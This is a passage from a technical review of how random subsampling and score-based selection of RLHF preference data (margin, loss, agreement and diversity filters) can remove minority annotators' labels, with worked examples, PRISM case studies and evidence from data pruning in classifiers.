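Kalton and colleagues stress that each estimate from a survey has its own design effect. In preference data, ρ is probably high for a taste for a certain length or format, which applies to almost every pair, and low for factual accuracy, where the better answer depends on the question. A developer therefore can't use one design effect for everything that annotators care about in a dataset.

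The same formula shows why more people are usually more useful than more labels per person. If the group's 20 members labelled 100 pairs each instead of 50, their 2,000 pairs would be worth about 183 independent ones, up from 170. If the developer instead found 20 more members and asked each for 50 labels, the 2,000 pairs would be worth about 340. The formula also gives a reason not to draw whole annotators, because if one member of the group is among the 20 people drawn, that person's 50 pairs are worth only between eight and nine independent ones.

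### Age, religion and country together

A group large enough to study as a whole may contain subgroups that are too small. Suppose the 20 members of the small group share a religion and are spread evenly over five countries and four age bands, so that each combination of country and age contains one person with 50 pairs. Like the harm category with 50 pairs, each combination has a 36% chance of disappearing after random subsampling. On average, about seven of the 20 combinations will be empty, even though the religion's expected share is still 2%.

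In real data, many combinations of demographic traits are empty before any subsampling. PRISM has 31 Muslim participants and 106 participants aged 65 or older. If age and religion were unrelated, about two people would belong to both groups, and most combinations would be empty once they were also divided by country. PRISM has only one participant born in each of 23 countries, including Nepal, Kenya and Colombia. A random subsample of half the participants has a 50% chance of losing any given one of these countries.

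Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few people to test so many sparse combinations. They merged countries into regions and small ethnic groups into larger categories, but this can hide losses within a region or category. Of the participants born in the Middle East, 94% come from Israel, so a subsample could keep nearly everyone from the region and lose every other country in it. Their "Other" ethnicity category combines Indigenous people with people who identify as Middle Eastern or Arab, two groups that have little in common except being small in the data.

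### Letting a sample choose the model

In PRISM's third case study, Kirk and colleagues examined how relying on a small or one-sided sample affects everyone else. They write that an ideal experiment would train language models on feedback from different samples, such as 100 American men, and measure how well each model served other people, such as American women. Because that was beyond the scope of their work, they instead found each sample's favourite among the 21 existing models and calculated how the rest of the population would fare if everyone had to use it.

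The researchers used the census-matched samples of about 300 people each from the United States and the United Kingdom. In four versions of the experiment, they repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random from the whole national sample. In three others, they drew 100 people only from men, only from White participants, or only from people aged 45 or over. For each draw, they chose the model with the highest average rating. They then measured welfare under that choice for the whole national sample, and separately for participants who were not men, were not White or were under 45. They measured welfare by the average rating people had given the chosen model, and by how often people had picked its answer as the best when it was among those they saw.

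Smaller samples were more likely to choose a worse model. For any level of welfare, a larger random sample appeared at least as likely as a smaller one to choose a model that reached it. This is partly because smaller samples have fewer ratings behind each choice. In a related analysis of the balanced part of PRISM, samples of 100 people included, on average, 63 who had rated any given model and 13 who had compared any given pair. In samples of 10, these averages fell to six and one, and almost any model could come near the top.

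Samples from one part of the population tended to produce worse results for the people they left out. When 100 American men chose the model, the US population as a whole also did worse than when a random 100 chose. When 100 White participants chose, however, the US population as a whole appeared to do better than when a representative 100 chose. Non-White participants did worse, but a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-White sample. A probable reason for the higher average is that White people are a majority of the US sample, so their favourite model scores well overall, and a more uniform group of 100 can identify it more reliably.

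On the US data, the most popular model won 45% of the time when participants saw it, usually beside three others. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but people still preferred another answer in more than half of cases. Giving everybody the same model therefore causes a large loss even with a perfect sample, and poor sampling adds to it.

The results were similar in the UK data and in a version of the analysis that filled in ratings for models a participant had not seen. Kirk and colleagues caution that samples matched on age, gender and ethnicity may be unrepresentative in other ways. They also can't tell whether groups preferred different models because their tastes differed or because they discussed different subjects.

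These results come directly from human preference data, but they concern choosing a finished model, not training a new one. When a sample is used to choose among 21 models, everyone receives the same winner. Training adjusts a model on every pair, so the model can learn one style for medical questions and another for religious ones. Subsampling training data could therefore harm small groups less than the case study suggests. It could also harm them more, because all 21 models were already competent, whereas a newly trained model may handle a subject badly if few or no pairs cover it.

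### Training on fewer annotators

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, trained models on selected PRISM annotators. They chose the annotators by lottery, as citizens' assemblies do, with quotas that make each panel resemble the US adult population in seven respects, including age, religion and education. One panel of 145 people supplied 5,737 pairs, compared with 57,750 pairs from all 1,394 annotators. They trained Llama models on both sets with DPO. GPT-5.2 then judged the models' answers to 3,000 questions against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped to write. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, won 62% of comparisons when trained on the panel instead of on everyone.

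A tenth of the pairs was enough to beat the full data on this test, but the panel was not a random subsample. Its quotas matched the country whose principles the judge applied, while the full dataset drew on people from around the world. None of the five models in the main comparison was trained on 145 people drawn at random, so we can't separate the effect of a smaller dataset from that of a different mix of people. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, quotas this tight would guarantee three members on a panel of 145. A random draw would also average about three, but 5% of the time it would include none.

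For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years after the original study and asked them to compare four models without knowing which was which. The participants preferred a model trained on everyone's pooled PRISM preferences to the generic version of the same model, and a version adapted to each person's own ratings did only slightly better. Pooled data can therefore serve a varied population fairly well on average. The researchers did not vary the number of annotators or pairs, so we can't tell from this experiment how small the pool could become before people from small groups noticed the difference.

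## Which preferences do selection scores discard?

Many selection scores depend on a pair's label, which random subsampling ignores. When the label contradicts the scoring model's prediction, some rules give the pair a low score and others a high one. A group whose members often choose the less popular response can therefore lose nearly all its labels, or supply most of the selected ones. The papers that introduce these rules explain how they work, but hardly anyone has measured their effect on a minority's labels, so it mostly has to be calculated.

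### One question and 1,000 labels

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs of responses to people asking for comfort after a death. In every pair, response A is secular, response B draws on religion, and the two are otherwise equally good. Each pair has one label, from a different annotator. Nine hundred annotators chose A, and the other 100, all from a small religious group, chose B.

A reward model fitted to these labels has no information about who gave them, so its best prediction is always a 90% probability of A. Under the usual formula, A's score then exceeds B's by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The reward margin is therefore +2.2 for the 900 A-labelled pairs and −2.2 for the 100 B-labelled pairs. The loss measures how badly the model predicted a label. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that label, which is 0.11 for an A label and 2.30 for a B label.

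| What the developer keeps | B labels among them |
|---|---|
| 500 random pairs | about 50 |
| 500 pairs with the largest margins | 0 |
| 500 pairs with the lowest loss | 0 |
| 100 pairs with the highest loss | 100 |
| 500 pairs with the largest margins, ignoring the sign | about 50 |
| 500 pairs with the most varied prompts | about 50 |

Training on all 1,000 pairs keeps the two preferences in balance. Each label pulls on the margin with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice. The 900 A labels pull with 0.1 each and the 100 B labels with 0.9 each, so both sides total 90. If the developer removes every B label, training pushes the model towards choosing A every time. If only B labels remain, training pushes it towards B, although 90% of annotators preferred A.

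### Large margins and low losses

*Less is More* (Deng et al.) scores each pair with two margins. The first comes from an existing reward model. The second, called the implicit margin, comes from a small language model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs, and measures how much this training raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The method converts each margin to a number between 0 and 1 and combines the two numbers, *p* and *q*, as *pq*/(*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)). Values of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.90, while 0.8 and 0.1 give only 0.31, so one low margin is enough to rule out most pairs. The method keeps the highest-scoring pairs and excludes those with negative margins, which in the example include every B label.

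They also tested training a model on only the pairs with the most negative margins. Two of their datasets, a collection of Reddit post summaries and HH-RLHF, have human labels. The table gives the win rates of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, as judged by GPT-4. Every training set except the last has 2,000 pairs.

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% |
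| Largest reward-model margins | 66.3% | 82.3% |
| Most negative reward-model margins | 22.0% | 69.8% |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8% | 92.3% |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8% | 32.0% |
| Highest combined score | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% |

Deng and colleagues describe the harmful pairs as toxic. Pairs with negative margins clearly lower a model's win rate as judged by GPT-4, but this doesn't prove that their labels are mistakes. If GPT-4's judgments match the majority's preferences, a model trained on a minority's honest choices will also lose. The researchers found that the negative pairs were as easy to learn as the positive ones, but this doesn't show whether the labels are mistakes either. Because the pairs were selected for contradicting the same scoring model, their labels would form a consistent pattern even if every one were a mistake.

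The two margins were also only weakly correlated, so they pick out different pairs. On HH-RLHF, the pairs with the lowest reward-model margins did far less damage than those with the lowest implicit margins. The choice of scoring model therefore partly determines whose labels a developer loses.

Selective DPO removes pairs that are hard to learn. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split the data in half, train a model on each half and measure its loss on the other half. They do this three times, average the losses for each pair, and keep the pairs with the lowest averages. With the easiest half of UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 18.2% to 24.9%. On another dataset, the best share to keep rose with model size, from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Keeping 81% would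 still remove all the B labels in the example, because they are the hardest 10%.

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. Their evidence is that different models learn pairs in much the same order, and that reversing the labels of the hardest 40% did not improve training. But a minority's preferences would also be hard to learn in every run. In the example, even a much larger model couldn't predict the B labels, because nothing in the text shows which annotator will judge the pair. Minority annotators can't have caused the results on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the labels, but they could cause some of the difficulty in a dataset with human labels.

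LossDiff-IRM, which keeps pairs in the middle range on two scores, can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues designed it to approximate a pair's influence, which measures whether training on the pair also reduces the loss on a separate validation set. Calculating the influence of 5,000 pairs took about ten hours for a 1-billion-parameter model, while the approximation took five minutes. The researchers drop pairs with very low influence because they are probably noise, and pairs with very high influence because they lead to overfitting.

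In the example, a validation set with the same 90/10 split pushes a model towards A until it has learned that split. B-labelled pairs push the model the other way, so they have the lowest influence. If all the validation labels came from the religious group, the A-labelled pairs would have the lowest influence instead. Whoever chooses the validation set therefore helps decide which annotators' labels look like noise.

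### Larger or smaller margins?

Some researchers prefer pairs with small margins because a model learns little from a pair it already ranks correctly and confidently. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) proposes keeping the pairs with the smallest implicit margins. Its mathematical argument covers only pairs whose margin is zero or positive. A developer who counts negative margins as small would select the B-labelled pairs in the example first, while one who excludes negative margins would discard all of those pairs.

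In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches. They look for pairs where a reward model scores the two responses very differently and the language model doesn't yet. To score a pair, they subtract the absolute value of the implicit margin from the absolute value of the reward model's margin. Because they use absolute values, the score doesn't show which response each model rated higher.

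In one example, the reward model favoured the labelled response by 6.2 points, while the language model favoured the other one by 5.5. The pair scores 0.7 with absolute values, below the average of about 1.3, whereas signed margins would give it 6.2 − (−5.5) = 11.7 and rank it near the top. The language model was right in this case, because the labelled response was a wrong answer. Across two models and two tests, training on the highest-scoring 40% of pairs gave win rates 2.5 to 7.1 points higher than training on a random 40%.

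With absolute margins, the A and B labels in the example are tied, so the B labels keep their share of about 10%. But this would not have helped a minority in Huang and colleagues' data, because a reward model chose all the labels. If that model preferred A, it would have labeled every pair A before selection began.

How a rule treats negative margins therefore affects dissenting annotators more than whether it favours large or small ones. A margin is negative when the label contradicts the scoring model, so a rule that excludes negative margins removes these labels, while one that favours them selects more of them. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) deliberately favours negative margins, using labels already known to come from a cultural minority.

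### Agreement between qualities and between people

One response can be more helpful than another but less truthful. In *Beyond Single*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a score called preference divergence to detect such conflicts among UltraFeedback's four quality ratings. In nearly 30% of the samples, a rating for one quality conflicted with the overall preference.

The researchers train a small reward model for each quality. For a pair labelled on helpfulness, they calculate the margins from the other three models, scale them to lie between −1 and 1, and negate their sum to get the pair's divergence. Scaled margins of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 give a divergence of −1.6, so the pair is likely to be kept. Scaled margins of 0.2, −0.6 and −0.4 give a divergence of +0.8, so the pair is likely to be discarded. The version published in 2026 as *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained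 Preferences* reports better results from 30% of the data than from all of it.

This rule can affect minorities in two ways. If the religious group in the example were outvoted on all four qualities, the A-labelled pairs would have a divergence of −3 and the B-labelled pairs +3, so the rule would remove the B labels first. If annotators instead agree on each quality but differ in how much weight they give it, the rule removes labels on both sides. Some people prefer a cautious answer and others a more useful one, and they disagree most when neither response is better in both respects. The rule is designed to avoid these pairs, which show how people make the trade-off.

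An agreement filter compares several people's labels on the same pair. Suppose three random annotators judge each of the 1,000 pairs, and each has a 10% chance of preferring B. All three choose A on about 729 pairs and B on about one. A filter that requires unanimity keeps only these 730 pairs, so B's share falls from 10% to about 0.1%. Taking the majority's choice on every pair would leave B with 2.8%. The unanimity filter also removes 27% of these contested pairs but hardly any pairs on which everybody agrees, so the contested subject makes up a smaller share of the training data.

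### Pairs the model is unsure about

Uncertainty rules select pairs for which the model's prediction is close to 50%. If a developer applies such a rule before labelling, the rule favours subjects on which annotators are evenly divided, provided the model has learned that they are. In the example, the prediction is 90% for every pair, so a developer would probably choose pairs from a subject with a 60/40 split instead. The rule cannot favour A or B labels at this stage, because none exist yet.

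*Skywork-Reward-V2* selects pairs using both the reward model's uncertainty and its errors. Its developers test the model on pairs that people have checked, then search a large pool for similar ones. They retrieve up to eight similar pairs for each checked pair the model ranks wrongly, and 8 × (1 − *p*), rounded up, for each one it ranks correctly with probability *p*. In the example, they would retrieve one new pair for each of the 900 A labels and eight for each of the 100 B labels, so the dissenting labels would account for 800 of the 1,700 retrievals.

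But language models label the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Nine out of ten of those examples would favour A, so the models would probably choose A too. The rule therefore adds pairs on the subject of the disagreement, but not necessarily labels from the people who dissented. In a later, automatic stage, the developers keep a pair without relabelling it if the reward model is confident enough in the existing label. They use this stage only for pairs that didn't originally have human labels.

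### Covering the range of prompts

A developer can also ignore the labels and choose prompts that differ from one another. A common method is to convert each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning, group similar prompts into clusters and take a fixed number from each. The *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), on a Chinese family of models, describes filtering prompts for quality and diversity before sending them to annotators. The developers kept only Chinese and English prompts because of the languages their annotators knew, which narrowed the range of contexts from the start.

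This approach can protect a rare context. Suppose 10,000 pairs fall into 50 clusters, one of which contains 40 pairs about Nepali funeral customs. A random tenth of the dataset would include four of these pairs on average. Taking 20 pairs from every cluster also gives 1,000 pairs, but keeps 20 of the 40. The same method works for a rare kind of harm if its prompts form their own cluster.

Selecting for varied prompts doesn't protect people who answer the same prompts differently. If a tenth of the labels in the funeral cluster are from dissenting annotators, the 20 selected pairs will include about two of their labels, which is still a tenth. In the earlier example, 500 pairs with varied prompts would usually include between 41 and 59 B labels, the same range as a random draw.

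This assumes that prompts don't reveal who labelled them. PRISM suggests this is often roughly true, because most clusters of nearly identical questions came from a group of people at least as mixed as a random draw. A group that asks about different subjects from everyone else would gain some protection.

Clustering by the preferred response would put the 100 religious replies in one cluster and the 900 secular ones in another. Drawing equally from each cluster would raise B's share to 50%, which would greatly over-represent the group, or the mistakes if the B labels were mistakes. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) discusses another option, which is to choose whose feedback to obtain before any labels exist.

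### How real reward models differ from the example

The example assumes that the responses differ in only one way. In real data, one response may also be clearer or more accurate than the other, so the margins vary more. Suppose the margins follow a bell curve centered on +2.2 for A labels and −2.2 for B labels. The table shows how many of the 100 B labels then remain.

| Standard deviation of the margins | Kept among the top 500 pairs | Kept among the top 100 pairs |
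|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 |
| Random selection, for comparison | 50 | 10 |

The loss is less complete than in the simple version but still severe, and it gets worse as the developer keeps less data. Even when other differences between the responses matter a lot, selecting the top tenth leaves the minority with about a tenth of the labels it would keep in a random draw.

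The example also assumes that the text contains no clue about the annotator. If the user mentions a church or writes in Hindi, a reward model may learn that people in this situation prefer B. The B labels would then have positive margins and be kept. A model can also memorise the labels it was trained on, including unusual ones, and so give them positive margins. Selective DPO avoids this by scoring each pair with models that have not trained on it.

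The effect also depends on the size of the majority. With a 55/45 split, the fitted margin is only 0.2, so a large-margin rule would drop nearly all the pairs on this subject, whichever side their labels favour, and select less contested ones instead. But real margins don't shrink this reliably. As the HelpSteer2 results showed, a reward model can rate two responses almost as far apart when annotators are sharply divided as when they agree. The rule can then keep the majority's labels on contested pairs while dropping the minority's.

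The scoring model in the example learned from the same annotators whose labels it scores, but many developers use a reward model trained on other people's choices. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared such models with survey answers from different demographic groups and found that they consistently matched some groups' opinions more closely than others'. The ranking of groups was most consistent for income, with a correlation of 0.91, and much less consistent for ethnicity, at 0.3. The overall level of agreement depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. A majority group in the dataset could therefore lose labels if the scoring model reflects other people's opinions.

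Selection scores are likely to discard some preferences for short answers. Reward models tend to favour longer answers regardless of quality, so without a correction, labels from people who like short answers will often have negative margins. Preference divergence includes a correction because this bias would otherwise distort the selection. Length and detail were the most common cause of disagreement in both of the preference datasets examined earlier, so the bias could affect many annotators, whether or not they belong to a demographic minority.

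### Errors and minority preferences can look the same

Developers can reply that these filters remove real mistakes. Lee and colleagues give a clear example from UltraFeedback. The question was who sings "Jim Dandy" in the film *Overboard*, with only a short answer required. GPT-4 gave 2.75 points to the correct reply, LaVern Baker, and 3.25 to a reply that named Cher and then added another question and answer. No minority loses anything if a developer removes that label. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that, in most types of task, a sizeable share of the labels in open DPO datasets conflicted with a reward model's scores, and it recommends filtering by reward partly for this reason.

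Some of these labels are surely wrong, but correcting suspected errors improves the model less than removing difficult pairs does. When Gao and colleagues reversed the labels that a reward model identified as mistakes, Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate rose only from 18.2% to 19.1%. In the example, reversing labels would be worse for the religious group than deleting them, because its 100 labels would then favor the secular reply.

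With one label per pair, a developer can't know which labels are errors. Suppose that all 1,000 annotators in the example prefer the secular reply but click the wrong response 10% of the time. The dataset again has about 900 A labels and 100 B labels, spread over the same prompts and responses. Any score based only on this information will be the same for these mistakes as it was for the religious group's honest choices.

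Adding a label from another random annotator doesn't show whether the B labels are mistakes or real preferences, because the two labels will match on 82% of pairs (0.9² + 0.1²) either way. Asking the same people again does help. If the 100 B labels were accidents, only about ten of those annotators would choose B a second time, whereas all 100 would if the labels were stable preferences.

Developers can get similar information from annotators who judge many similar pairs. If 100 people label ten pairs each, random errors will give most of them zero, one or two B labels, whereas ten members of a religious group who all prefer B would give ten B labels each. Making this comparison requires a record of who supplied each label, which PRISM has but HH-RLHF lacks.

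Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, used repeated items to look for unstable judgements. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of these cases. One participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. A developer does not need to protect such an inconsistent preference about greetings as a minority view.

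In PluriHarms, however, removing inconsistent raters would remove many of the more permissive ones. The more consistent half of the raters judged prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so this filter would probably not remove any demographic group disproportionately.

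### The evidence on retention by group

No published experiment appears to have used one of these scores to select a small part of a human-labelled preference dataset and then measured retention rates or the trained model's accuracy for each group of annotators. The expected losses are therefore inferred from how the rules work and from calculations like those above. Outsiders can't check commercial practice either. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models, found no information on whether Google filters the human preference data it uses for Gemini.

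Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to this question, reported in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recorded their gender, age, ethnicity and politics, and had them rate 1,761 chatbot answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did.

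The researchers then trained seven models with DPO on the toxicity ratings, using five ways of handling disagreement: keeping every rating, taking the majority's rating, taking the average, taking only the first person's rating, or keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed. Since raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, the last rule would have left roughly one answer in seven, a real case of severe selection by agreement. Keeping every rating reduced the models' toxicity about 53% more than using the majority's rating. Some of this advantage may come from having more data, because there were 5,475 individual toxicity ratings but only 1,761 answers from which to take a majority rating.

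Ali and colleagues measured how the models behaved, not which raters' judgements each rule kept or how well each model matched a group's ratings. Their result suggests that discarding disagreement can worsen a model even on a measure that developers already use, but it doesn't show which raters are worse off. The citizens' panels that Sana and colleagues drew from PRISM come close to addressing that question in a different way, but their quotas selected people rather than labels.

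PRISM would allow a more direct test. A researcher could score its comparisons with a public reward model, keep the 10% with the largest margins, and count how many came from each age group, religion and region, then compare those counts with the counts from a random 10%. The counts would be imprecise for the smallest groups, but the test would show whether large-margin selection removes a much larger share of some groups' labels than of others'.

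## Does data pruning hurt small groups in other kinds of machine learning?

Researchers have also tested selection scores on classifiers, models that sort images or texts into a few fixed classes, where the practice is called data pruning. They found that pruning can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy on a small group while barely changing its average accuracy. The rule that causes this harm varies with the dataset and how much of it is kept. Other teams have checked whose pages and pictures developers remove when they filter web data. None of this work uses preference pairs, so it is only indirect evidence about them.

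### Birds on the wrong background

The closest controlled study is *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It compared five scores and five selection policies on ten datasets, eight of images and two of text. The policies keep the hardest examples, the easiest, those of medium difficulty, a mix of all difficulty levels, or a random selection.

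One of the datasets, Waterbirds, contains about 4,800 pictures of birds, each on a background of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land, so a classifier can get most pictures right by using only the background. Such a classifier will fail on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Waterbirds on land are the smallest of the four groups, with 56 pictures, or 1.2% of the data.

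Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 99% of landbirds on land, 95% of waterbirds on water, 80% of landbirds on water and 50% of waterbirds on land. Its worst-group accuracy is 50%, but its average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, is about 97%.

Dharmasiri and colleagues looked most closely at EL2N, a score that measures how far a preliminary model's prediction is from the correct label. With two classes, a picture scores 0.14 if the model gave the right class a probability of 90%, and 1.27 if it gave only 10%. These scores rank examples in the same order as the loss used to select preference pairs. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with average accuracy in brackets. The last column is for subsets in which the researchers made the four groups as equal as possible,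 using group labels that a developer would not normally have.

| Share of data kept | Random | Easiest | Hardest | Balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67.3% (97.3%) | 26.5% (94.9%) | 73.2% (97.9%) | 77.6% (98.0%) |
| 40% | 58.2% (96.6%) | 30.2% (95.2%) | 74.6% (98.0%) | 83.3% (97.7%) |
| 10% | 40.5% (95.3%) | 29.1% (95.1%) | 68.5% (96.7%) | 88.6% (95.6%) |
| 5% | 44.7% (95.3%) | 24.8% (94.8%) | 31.9% (85.2%) | 89.0% (92.2%) |

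When the researchers kept 40% of the data, worst-group accuracy differed by 53 percentage points between keeping the easiest examples and keeping balanced groups, while average accuracy differed by only 2.5 points. Differences of a few points in worst-group accuracy may be due to chance, since random selection did slightly better with 5% of the data than with 10%.

The easiest pictures are mostly those where the background matches the bird, because the preliminary model has learned to rely on the background. Keeping only these pictures removes the exceptions. Dharmasiri and colleagues measured this directly on a dataset of urban and country cars, each pictured with an object typical of one setting. Their measure of bias is 1 if the cars and objects are unrelated and, with two equally large classes, reaches 2 when one of the unusual combinations has disappeared. It was 1.92 in a random tenth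 of the data, 1.54 in the hardest tenth and 2.0 in the easiest tenth, so keeping the easiest tenth gave at least one unusual combination a retention rate of about zero.

The balanced subsets show that a high retention rate isn't enough either. Keeping 5% of Waterbirds leaves about 240 pictures, so the 56 waterbirds on land can make up almost a quarter of them. Keeping 40% leaves about 1,900 pictures, and the same 56 make up only 3%. Discarding more of the majority's pictures, as the smaller subset does, raised worst-group accuracy from 83.3% to 89.0%, although it lowered average accuracy.

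### Where the hardest examples mislead

Selecting the hardest examples kept more of the exceptions in Waterbirds and helped with larger subsets, but with only 5% of the data it did worse than random selection on both measures. The drop was even larger on MetaShift, a dataset of cats pictured mostly indoors and dogs pictured mostly outdoors. The hardest 40% gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.5%, compared with 73.8% for random selection, but the hardest 10% gave 11.4%, compared with 58.5%.

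Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, had already given a likely reason. They showed mathematically for a simple classifier, then confirmed on photographs, that keeping the hardest examples helps when data are plentiful and hurts when they are scarce. This is because a model learns the rough outline of a task from easy examples and the details from hard ones. But in the smallest subsets that Dharmasiri and colleagues tested, keeping the easiest examples mainly improved average accuracy, and worst-group accuracy usually stayed below that of random selection.

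Hard examples also include mislabelled and very unusual ones. To separate this problem from group balance, Dharmasiri and colleagues took the same number of pictures from each group, choosing either random pictures, the easiest or the hardest. The hardest pictures gave the same worst-group accuracy as random ones, or lower. In several very small subsets, discarding the hardest 3% of examples before selecting the next hardest prevented the worst failures. Equal numbers therefore don't guarantee good results for a small group if its examples are poor.

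The pattern in Waterbirds does not hold everywhere. The table gives worst-group accuracy on five of the datasets when 40% of the data remain.

| Dataset | Random | Easiest | Hardest | Balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 30.2% | 74.6% | 83.3% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 73.8% | 58.6% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| CelebA (celebrities' hair colour) | 58.9% | 79.0% | 38.3% | 71.1% |
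| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 77.4% | 43.2% | 63.0% | 72.0% |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 60.5% | 46.0% | 46.0% | 57.6% |

Across all ten datasets, the hardest 40% of examples did better than random selection on six, the same on one and worse on three. The easiest 40% did worse than random selection on nine. The three datasets where the hardest examples did worse include the only two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Balancing the groups also lowered worst-group accuracy on both text datasets.

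The CivilComments task is to classify online comments as toxic or neutral, and comments that mention gender, sexual orientation, race or religion are more likely to be labeled toxic. Classifiers trained on the hardest 10% of the data learned something close to the reverse of the correct rule. Their average accuracy on CivilComments was 10%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On MultiNLI, which has three classes, it was 19.5%, compared with about 33% from guessing.

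A probable explanation is that an ordinary classifier gets about a tenth of the comments wrong, so the hardest tenth is mostly comments whose labels contradict its predictions. A model trained only on those comments learns the opposite of what most of the data show, as it would if it were trained only on the religious minority's labels in the example of bereaved users. Annotators often disagree about toxicity, so CivilComments is probably a better guide to preference data than pictures of birds are.

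### Scores that ignore the labels

Three of the five scores require a preliminary model trained on the labels. The other two measure how far an example lies from similar ones, using an existing model's numerical descriptions of the images or texts. On the more realistic datasets, these distances were almost no help in identifying exceptions. When Dharmasiri and colleagues used the distance to the nearest cluster to select a tenth of the car pictures, bias stayed at 1.92 or 1.93 under every policy, almost the same as in a random tenth.

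This agrees with the earlier calculation that choosing varied prompts leaves a dissenting minority's share of the labels about the same. But such scores can still hurt small groups. When the same distance score was used to choose 40% of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 37.1% with the easiest examples kept to 69.2% with those of medium difficulty kept.

### Earlier work on whole classes

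Earlier studies mostly tested whether pruning harmed particular classes, such as one kind of animal, and their results looked more reassuring. Sorscher and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared its accuracy in each class with that of a classifier trained on all the photographs. Accuracy stayed about the same in nearly every class, whichever of three scores they used to select the photographs. The classes that were hardest to begin with lost slightly more accuracy than the others.

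But they had first guaranteed each class at least half the images it would have had if all classes had shrunk equally. When 80% of the data remain, no class can fall below 40% of its original size. They added this safeguard because every selection score they tried, whether it removed easy or hard images, made class sizes more unequal, and this imbalance lowered accuracy. They described the analysis as preliminary, and it doesn't show what happens to small groups within a class or after more severe pruning.

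In *DRoP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) found much larger losses without this protection. One method keeps the images on which a model's confidence fluctuated most during training. It gave some of the best average accuracies on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, but it deleted entire classes when it kept a tenth of the data.

### How DRoP sets its quotas

DRoP keeps more examples from the classes that a model finds difficult. A preliminary model trains on the whole dataset, and the developer measures its accuracy in each class on separate validation data. The share kept from class *k* is then

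*d*(1 − *r*<sub>*k*</sub>)/*Z*

where *d* is the share of the whole dataset to keep, *r*<sub>*k*</sub> is the accuracy in class *k*, and *Z* is the average error rate, weighted by class size. If a class would need more examples than it has, the developer keeps all of them and divides the remaining places among the other classes in proportion to their quotas. Within each class, DRoP chooses at random.

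Suppose three classes have 1,000 examples each. The quotas would be as follows.

| Accuracy in the class | Error rate | Kept from 1,500 places | Kept from 2,000 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 150 | 250 |
| 70% | 30% | 450 | 750 |
| 40% | 60% | 900 | 1,000 |

With 2,000 places, the formula at first gives the hardest class 1,200. It has only 1,000 examples, so the other 200 places go to the two easier classes in a ratio of one to three.

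Vysogorets and colleagues use a simple mathematical case to show why unequal quotas help. Two equally common classes form bell curves along a line, centred on −1 and 1, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. A classifier separates them at a single cut-off. The cut-off with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the narrow class and 12.1% of the wide one. Training on twice as many examples from the wide class as from the narrow one moves the cut-off so that both error rates are 9.1%. This lowers the wide class's error but raises the average error from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

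The experiments showed a similar trade-off. Training on half of CIFAR-100, selected with DRoP, raised worst-class accuracy to 45.4%, from 35.8% with the full dataset, but lowered average accuracy by almost 6 percentage points. Giving difficult classes more weight in training, without removing any data, raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points. Selecting examples at random within each class generally worked better than picking the hardest ones.

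Applying the quotas to the groups in Waterbirds also raised worst-group accuracy substantially. Average accuracy fell sharply once 40% or less of the data remained, because the small groups then made up too much of the training set. The researchers needed to know each picture's group to run this test.

### Whose web pages do quality filters remove?

Developers also filter the web text used to first train language models. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million English-language websites to identify their creators' interests, occupations and locations. They applied ten filters for quality or English to another page from each site. One filter was a set of rules on length, repetition, symbols and common words first used for the language model Gopher. The table gives some of the lowest and highest removal rates under these rules.

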